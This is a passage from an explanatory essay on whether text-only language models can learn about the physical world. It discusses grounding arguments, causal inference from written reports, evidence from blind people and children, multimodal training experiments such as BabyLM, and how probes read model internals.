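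Computing power also limits how much can be learned. Even a small model, with a billion parameters, would need 4 × 10²⁵ operations for a single pass over 6,700 trillion tokens, four times the budget in the trillion-token estimate. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) notes more generally that epiplexity measures how much structure is available but leaves out the resources a learner needs to acquire it.

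### LeCun's reply about redundancy

LeCun addressed part of this in 2024, before Finzi and colleagues published. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman suggested that language might contain more information than its bytes imply, because it is already compressed. LeCun agreed that this might be so, but said that compressed data is also less redundant, so a model trained to predict it learns less.

He is right that learning needs redundancy, but redundant data can contain little to learn. An hour of film of a blank wall is extremely redundant, and a model would learn everything in it within seconds. The low score for video supports this, since the repetition between frames seems to have reduced the structure per token.

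In the same interview, LeCun said that training a model to fill in missing parts works very well for text, but that about ten years of attempts to do the same with images and video had been "a complete failure". This also fits badly with the reply, because if redundancy determined how well this kind of learning works, it should have worked better for images and video than for text. LeCun attributes the difference to language having already left out most of the unpredictable detail, while a camera on a self-driving car records every leaf moving in the wind.

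This explanation agrees closely with the finding that over 99% of the information in small pictures is random. The measurements therefore undermine LeCun's byte count but support his complaint about predicting pixels. They don't test his preferred method, because epiplexity requires a model that assigns a probability to the exact data, and a joint-embedding model predicts only an abstract summary. Replacing pixels with codes nearly triples the structure that a network learns from an image in the 32 × 32 settings, so a better summary might let it learn even more. Video's low score may therefore be due as much to next-token prediction as to video itself.

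### Whether the structure is useful

Epiplexity counts every regularity that helps prediction. Web text has many regularities in spelling, grammar and page layout that don't help predict events in the world, such as whether a stack of plates will fall. Nobody has separated these from the regularities that reflect the world, so text's lead in the rankings could shrink or grow if only regularities about the world counted.

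The benefit of learning extra structure can depend on the task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same chess games in two formats. One gave the moves first and then the final position, which is simple to calculate from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to work backward to the moves. The position-first format contained more structural information. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, the position-first network was clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at solving chess puzzles.

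*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) makes the objection mathematically precise for a simplified version of epiplexity, which Zhang and Levin devised so that a network could train directly to increase its score. The paper proves that two networks can get identical scores on the same images even though a simple classifier sorts the images perfectly using one network's representation and does no better than chance using the other's.

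They then trained image networks on the 1.28 million pictures in the standard ImageNet collection. One network was trained to raise the simplified score, measured from partly masked pictures. It spread its information very evenly, and a classifier using its representation identified 7.0% of the test images correctly. A second network, trained to make its representation predictable, produced a far more predictable one, but the classifier's accuracy was only 3.3%. Both accuracies are very low because the networks saw each picture only ten times and learned without labels. The experiment also tests the simplified score, not epiplexity itself. But the proof doesn't depend on the low accuracies, and Finzi and colleagues give the same warning about their own measure.

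*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a more direct target, the number of bits that a learner's internal state contains about the hidden structure of its environment. For text, this would mean measuring a model's information about the kitchen and ignoring its information about the style of cookbooks. Researchers can calculate this number only when they know the hidden structure, as they do in a simulated world they built. For other data, the paper instead uses a compression measure like that of Finzi and colleagues.

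## Arguments about whether text determines the world it describes

Measuring how much text reveals about the world only makes sense if text can reveal something about it at all. Some philosophers and linguists deny that it can. In their view, a learner with only text can master the relations between words but never reach the things the words stand for, however much text it sees. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) calls this the most commonly accepted view, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided.

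### The Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" leads to the characters for "horse" and "stripes", whose entries lead to more characters. Someone who already spoke another language might manage, as the scholars who deciphered ancient scripts did, by using their knowledge of the world and of what people tend to write about. Harnad thinks a learner with no first language would go from one set of characters to another forever without learning what any of them mean, and he adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not change this.

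Harnad's solution is to connect a basic set of words to perception. Once a learner can recognize horses and stripes by sight, it can learn "zebra" from the words "horse with stripes" and recognize the first zebra it sees. It can learn the rest of its vocabulary the same way, so even on his account most learning could come from text. He suggested that neural networks could learn the basic set from images paired with names. That seems to describe a model trained on captioned pictures, but Harnad has since rejected the idea of adding a little perception to a finished language model. In the blog post *Can Toy Robotic Capacities Make Top-Down Meet Bottom-Up?*, he calls a robot that ran on ChatGPT "still ungrounded" because it could recognize and handle only a few of the things it could talk about. He points out that a two-year-old learns to recognize things first and then builds language on top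 of that ability.

The argument is weaker as a claim about what models can do. In another footnote, Harnad says that grounding is a problem for explaining minds, not for AI in general. If an ungrounded system performs well, its symbols don't need to mean anything to it. He suspected that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. But his argument doesn't rule out a text-only model that predicts as well as an adult whether a stack of plates will fall.

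*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also points out that Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. A language model instead represents each word as a long list of numbers that reflects how people use it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) compares a language to a shared lookup table. Text shows which entries are similar and how they combine, while the content of each entry comes from the senses. A text-only model therefore has to infer the content from neighboring entries, much as people born blind learn what animals look like. Those relations may be most of what a model needs to predict events. Harnad now accepts that ChatGPT does far better than he would have expected without grounding, and his *Language Writ Large* (2024) suggests that language at very large scale has regularities that partly make up for the lack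 of grounding.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is nearly always about something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns to predict one islander's replies well enough to cut the cable and take that person's place.

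The octopus handles small talk well. Then the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends the kind of praise that followed similar messages in the past. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the same question.

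The story assumes that text contains no usable evidence of what people are trying to communicate. The octopus also has unusually limited material to learn from. Two people chatting may never explain how to fend off a bear, whereas a language model's training text includes survival guides and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the octopus may listen for as long as it likes, but more small talk would not add the missing variety. They also argue that without meaning, the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. A network that generalizes does not need to do this. Current chatbots answer the bear question sensibly, so the prediction about behavior now looks wrong, though most of these chatbots have also trained on pictures. Their answers do not affect the claim about meaning, because it follows from the definition.

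Bender and Koller themselves discuss programs that learn to translate between two languages from separate collections of text, with no translated examples. They concede that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they reply that accurate translation may not require understanding. However, if a system can translate accurately without understanding, it might also reason accurately about kitchens without understanding, and their argument would then have little bearing on performance.

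In another thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the valid Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without showing it any program's output, and then asking it to run one. They think the model would have no way to learn how. However, programmers also write tests that state what result a piece of code should give, and these tests are text too. Bender and Koller answer that the model would first have to know what a test is.

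### A proof about secret numbers

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyzes mathematically how much a learner could find out about meaning from tests of whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner chooses the tests and always gets a correct answer. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the tests are enough to work out which expressions mean the same. To interpret "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with an equal value, such as "8". Two expressions mean the same if they lead to the same string.

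The method can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of programming languages that differ only in a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program checks whether some number n is less than M, and the learner has to work out when this check is equivalent to writing "True". If the two have matched for every n up to 1,000, M could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case the check fails from n = 1,001 onward. However many values the learner tries, a larger finite M remains possible, so no procedure can succeed for every language in the family.

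This result depends on requiring the learner to be right in every context, including those with numbers larger than any it has tested. Merrill and colleagues note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. Sight would not obviously help, since someone watching a machine make the comparisons would also see only finitely many. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder, partly because words such as "that" can depend on what is in front of the speaker.

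### Predicting the murderer

Ilya Sutskever's best-known example for his claim that prediction requires understanding is a detective story. Finzi and colleagues quote a 2019 version, in which a model reaches the point where the book reveals the criminal's name. Sutskever says that if the model can predict the name, it must have worked out from the evidence who did it. Finzi and colleagues add that the story's author never had to work this out, since the author could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. Predicting a text may therefore take reasoning that writing it did not.

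They tested this idea with the row-of-cells rules they had used to measure structural information. A program generated random rows of 32 cells and applied rule 30 four times. The network saw the starting row with the first few cells removed and had to predict the final row. Because the missing cells were random, even a perfect predictor would have one bit of uncertainty for each of them, and the network's loss fell to exactly that level. Its behavior was consistent with trying every possible set of values for the missing cells and discarding those that conflicted with the final row as its cells appeared. The program that made the data did not need to do this, because it only ran the rule forward. But the computing power needed to train the network grew exponentially with the number of missing cells.

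A second experiment, which had an easier solution, used sequences of 512 symbols from an alphabet of eight, generated from a table of the probability of each symbol following each other symbol. The network was given the table with some parts missing. It learned to use the parts it was given and to estimate the others from the sequence so far, although the generating program used the complete table and estimated nothing. The network learned the most structure when only part of the table was missing, because it then needed both procedures.

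These results answer the objection that a model can only copy the procedures behind its training data. They don't show that a model will find the right procedure in ordinary text, because each dataset followed one exact rule and the network had no easier way to reach the best score. A model trained on detective stories could improve its predictions by learning the plot convention that the first suspect is rarely guilty, without learning anything about real murders.

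### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the text of a January 2023 address, challenges the assumption that a being must have had senses to think. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images. He argues that it could still think that one plus one is two and form ideas of cause, law and existence. Chalmers considers several theories that tie thought to perception, the body or the environment. He replies that each may hold for some concepts, such as red, but is much less plausible for all concepts, including the number two. He describes these arguments as quick and far from conclusive.

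Chalmers then gives the thinker language. After receiving sentences about Barack Obama's presidency and birthplace, it could think about Obama, as many people do who know him only from newspapers. The name reaches the thinker through a chain of speakers that goes back to Obama. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this kind of causal link from grounding through the senses and from grounding through membership in a community whose members give and ask for reasons. It concludes that language models depend on the grounding of the people who wrote the text, and so get around Harnad's problem without solving it.

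Chalmers accepts that a thinker of this kind would not fully grasp red, dancing or, arguably, space. Of these, space matters most for physical reasoning, but the thinker could still understand it mathematically. Engineering software without visual experience already uses mathematics to calculate whether a structure will stand. Lacking the experience of space may therefore affect the thinker's predictions less than it affects the thinker's inner life.

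He also asks what would happen if someone wrote out all of a multimodal model's images as text and gave them to a text-only model. He expects the two models to do about equally well on text questions if they are powerful enough and similar in design. As partial support, he notes that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 scored similarly on standardized exams. This is a good reply to the view that symbols are the wrong format, but it doesn't answer the bandwidth argument, because people have not written down everything a camera records.

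### What a report of an experiment settles

Causation raises a separate problem. Watching what happens does not, in general, show what would happen if someone stepped in and changed something. Suppose a warehouse keeps a log of 200 stacks of crates, recording only whether workers strapped each stack and whether it fell. Of the 100 strapped stacks, 25 fell. Of the 100 unstrapped ones, 20 fell. A model trained on the log could correctly predict that strapped stacks fall more often, but it couldn't say whether the manager should order more straps. One possibility is that workers mostly strap tall stacks, which are more likely to fall anyway:

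| | Strapped stacks that fell | Unstrapped stacks that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Tall | 24 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Low | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All | 25 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

Here a strap halves the risk for both tall and low stacks. If workers strapped all 200 stacks, about 35 would fall, compared with 70 if they strapped none. But the log would look the same if height made no difference and the straps themselves were pulling stacks over. In that case, strapping every stack would lead to 50 falls and strapping none would lead to 40.

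Now suppose the manager runs a trial and reports the results. A coin toss decides whether workers strap each of 400 similar stacks, half of them tall. Of the 200 strapped stacks, 35 fall, and of the 200 others, 70 fall. A reader can learn from this report that strapping reduces falls, which the log could not establish because the workers chose which stacks to strap. Text contains many such reports, from clinical trials to complaints about recipes. It also contains people's reasons for what they do, and a note that workers strap the tall stacks because they wobble would have been a useful warning about the log.

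A reader who knows only the totals in the trial report still can't tell whether straps help low stacks. The totals would be the same if straps cut the risk for tall stacks from 60% to 10% but raised it for low ones from 10% to 25%, perhaps by crushing the crates. In a warehouse with 200 low stacks, strapping them all would then increase falls from 20 to 50, rather than reduce them to 10 as it would if the table is right. Reports can also be false, and people may be more likely to write up the remedies that worked.

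Passive video has the same limit. A camera in the warehouse would have the advantage of recording the height of each stack, which the log omits. But it would not show how heavy the crates are, and the workers would still choose which stacks to strap. A viewer would learn as much about straps from a film of the coin-toss trial as from the written report, and could also see the heights. A child or robot that can strap a stack and see what happens is in a better position than a reader or a viewer, and so is a text-only model that can ask someone to run a trial and then read the result.

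*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes text as indirect evidence of a hidden state of the world that changes when someone acts. On this view, a model has to infer both the state and the effects of actions from what people wrote. The warehouse example shows that text is sometimes enough to infer these and sometimes fits several answers.

### Board positions and kitchens

Some written records completely determine a hidden state. For example, a list of the moves in a game of Othello determines where every piece is, and researchers have read the board from the internal activity of a model trained only on such lists. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, warns against drawing conclusions about the physical world from this result. He notes that two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper,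 but nobody can sweep a floor that way. He sees no reason to believe that words could completely describe a physical scene.

Spiegel is surely right about single descriptions. "The plates are stacked by the sink" leaves out how many there are and whether one is chipped. But a photograph also leaves things out, such as a crack on the far side, and people reason well from both. A model needs to learn from training how plates behave in general, and thousands of incomplete descriptions might teach it that even if none of them fully describes a particular kitchen. The details of that kitchen can come later, from a person's question or a robot's camera. Spiegel's objection has more force for skills such as sweeping, which depend on the kind of motor detail that Hassabis said people seldom write down.

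Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the world it describes. Spiegel cites evidence that the Othello model relied partly on rules of thumb that don't hold in every possible game. He suspects that language models likewise learn a vast number of rules about how words behave, because training rewards whatever predicts the next token and such rules may be easier to learn than a model of the world. Arguments about what text determines can't settle whether he is right, because that depends on what real models have learned internally.

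### Impossible or too expensive

If two possible worlds would have produced exactly the same writing, no amount of text or computing power will let a learner determine which one it is in. For example, perhaps nobody has ever written anything that depends on how hard a certain jar lid is to turn. A text-only model could then make a reasonable estimate from other lids, but it couldn't determine the answer. This limit covers only facts that have left no trace in writing. For many other facts, the evidence is in the text and the difficulty is extracting it.

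Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, put numbers on the cost for one part of meaning. A sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Suppose that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. After "John has two cats", they are then exactly as likely to say "John has a cat" as to repeat themselves, but less likely to say "John has a dog", which they believe only in some cases. For more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief, the proof gives a slightly longer test. Sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

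p(x, then y) / p(x, then stop) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then stop)

where p is the probability of a text. A model that knew these probabilities perfectly could therefore tell which sentences follow from which, without ever seeing a cat.

Estimating the probabilities of four-word sentences by counting would take about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly what GPT-3 trained on. For ten-word sentences it would take 10¹⁷, or about 100,000 times as many as in today's 30 trillion tokens, assuming 20 words per sentence. Networks can do better than counting because they estimate the probability of sentences they have never seen. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar test detected entailment well above chance in many real models, so real text did carry information about it. But the test worked in the opposite direction from the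 one the theory predicted, apparently because people repeat themselves more than the theory allowed for.

The missing-cell experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how quickly the required computation can grow when there is no shortcut. Ten missing cells can be filled in 1,024 ways, and twenty in about a million. A sensor that revealed ten of the twenty would reduce the possibilities to 1,024. If physical facts are hidden in text in a similar way, a camera could make a hopeless computation easy, even though the text already contained enough evidence. For those facts, the efficiency claim and the text-alone claim would both mean in practice that no text-only model anyone could afford to train would learn them.

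## Evidence from blind people and from children's experience

People born blind earn degrees, raise children and run businesses, although as children they received almost none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in LeCun's calculation. General reasoning therefore doesn't depend on that data. It is harder to say how much of their success comes from language, because blind people also learn by touch and hearing and work things out for themselves. Researchers have tried to separate these sources by asking blind people about things that people usually learn by looking.

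### What animals look like

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults, giving them only the names of animals, in Braille or print. Another 35 sighted people did the tasks online. Participants first ranked 13 animals by size. The groups' average rankings were nearly identical, and 15 of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted ones. However, individual blind participants' rankings agreed less with the online group's than sighted participants' did, at 50% on average compared with 81%.

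Participants also sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles, once by shape, once by skin texture and once by color. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the sortings were identical and 0 means they were unrelated. The last column measures how easily sighted people put each feature into words, calculated as roughly the chance that two words drawn at random from their descriptions are the same.

| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Sighted individual with sighted group | Blind individual with sighted group | Ease of description |
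|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Color | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on color, even though it is the easiest feature to describe, which suggests that they don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that ostriches are birds and that birds have wings can work out a good deal about an ostrich's shape, but no one can work out that polar bears are white from knowing that they are bears.

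The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich has the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inferring an animal's features from its kind was sometimes more accurate than relying on sight. More than half the blind participants said that sharks have scales, while three quarters of the sighted participants said skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

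Kim and colleagues could not exclude another explanation, which goes back to the philosopher John Locke. Blind people have felt round and long things, so a description of a shape means something to them that a description of a color does not. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis also replied, in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (2019), that sighted people's talk does not help anyone learn the typical colors of animals. If so, the poor results for color may come from what people leave unsaid rather than from how blind people learn.

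### Color without sight or touch

Color is the better test of what language can do without the senses, because only sight detects it. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study in which Kim's team tested 20 blind and 19 sighted adults. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same color, and thought two books were less likely to match. They also reasoned similarly about objects the researchers had invented, such as gems used for power on an imaginary island. Neither group could have seen these objects, so their answers had to come from a general understanding of why things have the colors they do.

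Blind people do learn some isolated facts about color through language. Most know that school buses are yellow, which nobody could infer. In *Learning about color from language*, Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) found that many people blind from birth also associate colors with adjectives, such as red with "hot", much as sighted people do. But blind people may know facts about color without using them. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables but did not use color when sorting them.

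In 2025, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4, which they describe as trained only on text, to guess how many colors each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and only one object in each pair benefits from being colorful, such as a fairy tale book paired with an instruction manual. All three guessed more colors for the objects that benefit, by about the same amount.

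The guesses of individual blind participants had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's guesses correlated with those of both blind and sighted individuals at an average of 0.50. So text contains much of the information needed for the task, and a model can extract it without having touched or heard anything. GPT-4 still made some strange guesses. Its guess for scrapbooking tape was 4.75 standard deviations above its average, while the sighted group's guess was slightly below their average.

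The comparison within pairs is a harder test because it removes whatever the two shapes have in common. Here GPT-4 agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not significantly with the sighted group (0.23). Learning from language may lead people and models to some of the same guesses, but with only 30 pairs the evidence is only suggestive. GPT-4's explanations don't help settle the question, since it explained one guess about manuals as if it had seen them, beginning "Most I've seen".

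Models have one clear advantage over blind people here because they read much more text. Hauptman and colleagues note that text-trained GPT-4 correctly labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink, facts that few people would hear in conversation. Smaller models do worse, and some label bananas green, apparently because writers mention a banana's color more often when it is unusual. Training on more text, without pictures, seems to have fixed these errors, which had looked like the result of being unable to see.

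### Touch and the deafblind

Touch can replace sight for things small enough to handle. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* found that, when asked to describe objects by gesture alone, blind people gestured as often as sighted people for things they could pick up, but less often for animals and large objects. Blind people also listed fewer perceptual features of animals.

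Blind people still experience the world directly through their other senses, which limits what their reasoning can tell us about language models. A blind child drops cups, trips over chairs and hears plates break, and someone usually reacts. A blind waiter has felt a stack of plates start to tip. The reasoning of blind people is therefore strong evidence against a bandwidth argument that bases its total on the optic nerve, but it doesn't refute the claim that a learner needs some direct experience of the world.

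People who are both deaf and blind come closer to learning from language alone. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began to learn English through touch shortly before she was seven, and later earned a degree from Radcliffe College. *The implications of the tadoma method of speechreading for spoken language processing* (Reed, 1996) describes people who follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. Some of them became deafblind at around 18 months, yet their English compares favorably in many areas with that of hearing people. Rick Joy, who used the method, graduated from college and designed circuit boards for Hewlett-Packard for 30 years (Acoustics Today, 2019).

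The age at which teaching began may have mattered most for these people. Julia Brace lost her sight and hearing at four, so she had seen the world for more than twice as long as Keller. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, her teachers got little further than the simplest self-care, perhaps because she was already 18 when she started school. But accounts of Brace's progress differ, and two cases aren't enough to separate the effect of early teaching from the effects of other differences between the two women's lives.

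Even Keller had a year and a half of sight and hearing, and she had touch and movement all her life. People deafblind from birth would be a stricter test, but most never acquire a shared language. *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities* (Costain and Rose, 2026) attributes this partly to too little support and too few chances to join activities where people use language. Most also have other disabilities, and total loss of both senses is rare. The surveys the paper cites found no correlation between the degree of sensory loss and delays in thinking or communication. The difficulties of people deafblind from birth therefore can't show that reasoning fails for lack of sensory data. No human being has learned a language with no senses at all, because people can only receive language through a sense.

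### Other people's beliefs

Sight should matter for social reasoning too, since infants follow other people's gaze and read their faces long before they can talk. *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether children understand that someone else can be mistaken. In one task, a child found sunflower seeds in a thermos cup and had to work out what someone who had not opened it would think was inside. Harder stories involved one person's belief about another's belief.

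All the sighted children got full marks on both kinds of task by age eight, and all the blind children did by eleven. Among 7- to 10-year-olds, the 23 with total blindness scored significantly lower than the 60 sighted children, and the 33 with some remaining vision scored in between. Full marks on an easy test can hide differences, so Yang and colleagues gave 166 visually impaired participants aged 7 to 19 a subtler test that involved noticing a tactless remark. Age and verbal ability predicted their scores, but the amount of remaining vision did not.

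Earlier estimates of the delay vary. Several small studies found a delay of four to seven years on the simpler task, while *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found none when the tasks were verbal. Yang and colleagues point out that only three of the 24 visually impaired children in that study were totally blind.

Blind adults seem to reason about other minds as well as sighted adults do, but they get less information in a live conversation. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) found that they differed from sighted adults in recognizing what speakers felt and intended, but not in their ability to reason about it. A language model might likewise misjudge a quarrel because nobody told it that one of the people was rolling their eyes. The mistake would be a failure of training only if the model had never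 learned how quarrels go.

Because blind children eventually get full marks, their delay fits the efficiency claim better than the text-alone claim. Sight seems to make social reasoning easier to learn, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

### How many words a person hears

Blind children hear much the same language as sighted children, including words about seeing. They learn from far fewer words than a language model needs. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how many words a person has heard by different ages. A child surrounded by talk hears about a million words a month, and a child who hears little talk hears about 100,000. For the adult upper bound, Frank added reading two or three books a week for 10 to 15 years. The table compares these estimates with the roughly 20 trillion words in a current training set of 30 trillion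 tokens.

| Person | Words heard or read | Words in the model's text for each of the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little talk | 6 million | 3.3 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 330,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who has heard little talk and seldom reads | 30 million | 670,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who has heard a lot and reads heavily | 400 million | 50,000 |

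When Frank wrote, the gap was three to five orders of magnitude, and larger training sets have widened it since. Some of the gap may come from unfair comparisons, because researchers often test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. But Frank expects a gap to remain, since adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having heard or read a tiny fraction as much language.

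Frank offers three explanations for how children learn from so few words, all of which could be true: what evolution built into the brain, the richness of what children sense, and the way people talk with children and adjust to them. Blind children help test the second. If sight were what let children learn from so few words, blind children should need thousands of times as many. But if children hear talk at a constant rate, a blind child who reaches at eleven what sighted children reach at eight has heard only about 40% more words. Even if sighted children pass the simpler task at four and blind children at eleven, the blind children have heard less than three times as many.

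Vision therefore explains very little of the difference in sample efficiency, unless touch and hearing make up for almost all of its loss. This makes it less likely that video alone will make models learn as efficiently as children. It doesn't support the text-only approach either, because a model still needs tens of thousands of times as many words as a well-read adult, and nobody knows how much of that difference comes from having no senses at all.

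### Networks trained on a child's view

Researchers can test Frank's second explanation by giving a network some of what a child sees and hears, recorded with a head-mounted camera. The best-known recordings, called SAYCam, follow three young children for about two hours a week each. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports a total of 194 hours for one of them, known as child S, between the ages of 6 and 30 months.

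In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues reported in *Science* that a network could learn the meanings of many everyday words from the recordings of a single child. They trained it on video frames paired with what people were saying at the time. Training pushed the network to give a frame and its own utterance similar lists of numbers, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. A standard test of such networks is to pick the one picture of four that matches a word. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) puts the recordings in Vong's study at 61 hours, less than 0.4% of the waking time in LeCun's calculation.

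The network had an advantage that no child has, because networks of this kind go through the same recordings hundreds of times in shuffled order. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, removed most of that advantage by going through the recordings once, in order, and letting their network revisit only a limited store of earlier moments. It did better than other methods that learn from a stream and came much closer to matching a network trained in the usual way, but still performed worse than that network.

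The recordings are also harder to learn from than captioned photographs. Parents speak only now and then, and the thing they mention may be out of view or hard to pick out among other objects. In *Objects Before Words*, Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues (2026) gave their model a built-in tendency to pick out objects and follow them over time before attaching words to them. This raised accuracy 2.6 percentage points above that of the 2024 network.

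A result from a single child might not hold for others. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much usable data and extend the work to all three SAYCam children. A newer collection, BabyView, has 863 hours from 31 children, according to *EgoBabyVLM*.

These experiments bear on Harnad's argument more than on LeCun's. Harnad's argument requires a basic set of words to be connected to perception, and for everyday objects this takes surprisingly little data. But naming a cup in a picture is very different from predicting what will happen to it at the edge of a table. The networks also learned far too little language to test whether seeing cups improved their reasoning.

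### Images on a fixed budget of words

The BabyLM challenge bears more directly on that question. It is an annual competition, first held in 2023, to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the competition has this limit because children can acquire a language from fewer words. The 2024 and 2025 editions had a track for models that also learned from images. If images helped a model learn more from each word, the results from this track should have shown it.

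On the whole, adding images didn't help. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that most entries failed to beat the organizers' own baseline models and that training on images sometimes made a model's language worse. The models in *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) beat earlier baselines but still did worse than text-only models on tests of grammar. Averaging their weights with those of a text-only model recovered part of the lost performance.

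These results are hard to interpret because captions count toward the word limit. The organizers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text, and captions filled the other half of the limit. A model trained with pictures therefore had half as much text from conversations and stories, with short, repetitive descriptions of photographs replacing the rest.

A control run in *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) suggests that this exchange matters a great deal. The experiments used BLiMP, a test in which a model should assign a higher probability to "the plates are clean" than to "the plates is clean". Even without images, a control that matched the multimodal run's batches scored 5.71 percentage points below the text-only model. Passing each input through the same layers several times raised scores by 5.4 points in text-only training and 3.7 points with images, but did not reliably narrow the gap between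 them.

Grammar tests are also a poor way to measure the benefits of sight. A picture of plates doesn't help anyone choose between "is" and "are". *Augustinian BabyLM* similarly argues that a change affecting what words mean will show up only in tests of meaning. The results are good evidence that captioned photographs don't help a small model learn English grammar, but they provide much less evidence about whether the photographs would help it judge a stack of plates.

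Better methods did help in 2025. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that new training objectives and architectures tended to produce the best models, and that learning from a teacher model also worked well. The result with teacher models seems to support Frank's third explanation, although a teacher model may pass on what it learned from a much larger body of text.

The organizers have since dropped the image track. The 2026 rules (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026) allow entrants to use paired images and text in the main competition, where their models compete with text-only ones.

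## What text-only models represent about the physical world

Test scores like those in the BabyLM challenge measure only a model's outputs. Researchers can also record the activity inside a model and look for representations of the world, such as a map or the layout of a game board.

### How a probe works

As a language model reads, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers. A probe estimates some fact from one of these lists. To find out whether a model represents where cities are, a researcher could feed it the names of several thousand cities and record the list h that one layer produces for each. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, estimates latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the numbers in h:

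estimated location = W × h + b

The researcher fits the weights W and the constants b to most of the cities, leaving the language model unchanged, and then tests the probe on the rest. If the estimates for the remaining cities are accurate, the model's activity must contain information about location.

The model may not use this information. It could represent Lima's latitude without using it to answer whether Lima gets snow. To test for use, researchers change h so that the probe predicts a different location, then check whether the model's answers change to match.

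A flexible probe may also compute some of the information itself instead of reading it from the model. A large enough network could learn to work out a chess position from a list of moves, even though the list contains no picture of the board. Linear probes are too simple for this, which is why researchers tend to prefer them. But a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form, or that the researcher has labeled in the wrong terms.

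### The Othello board

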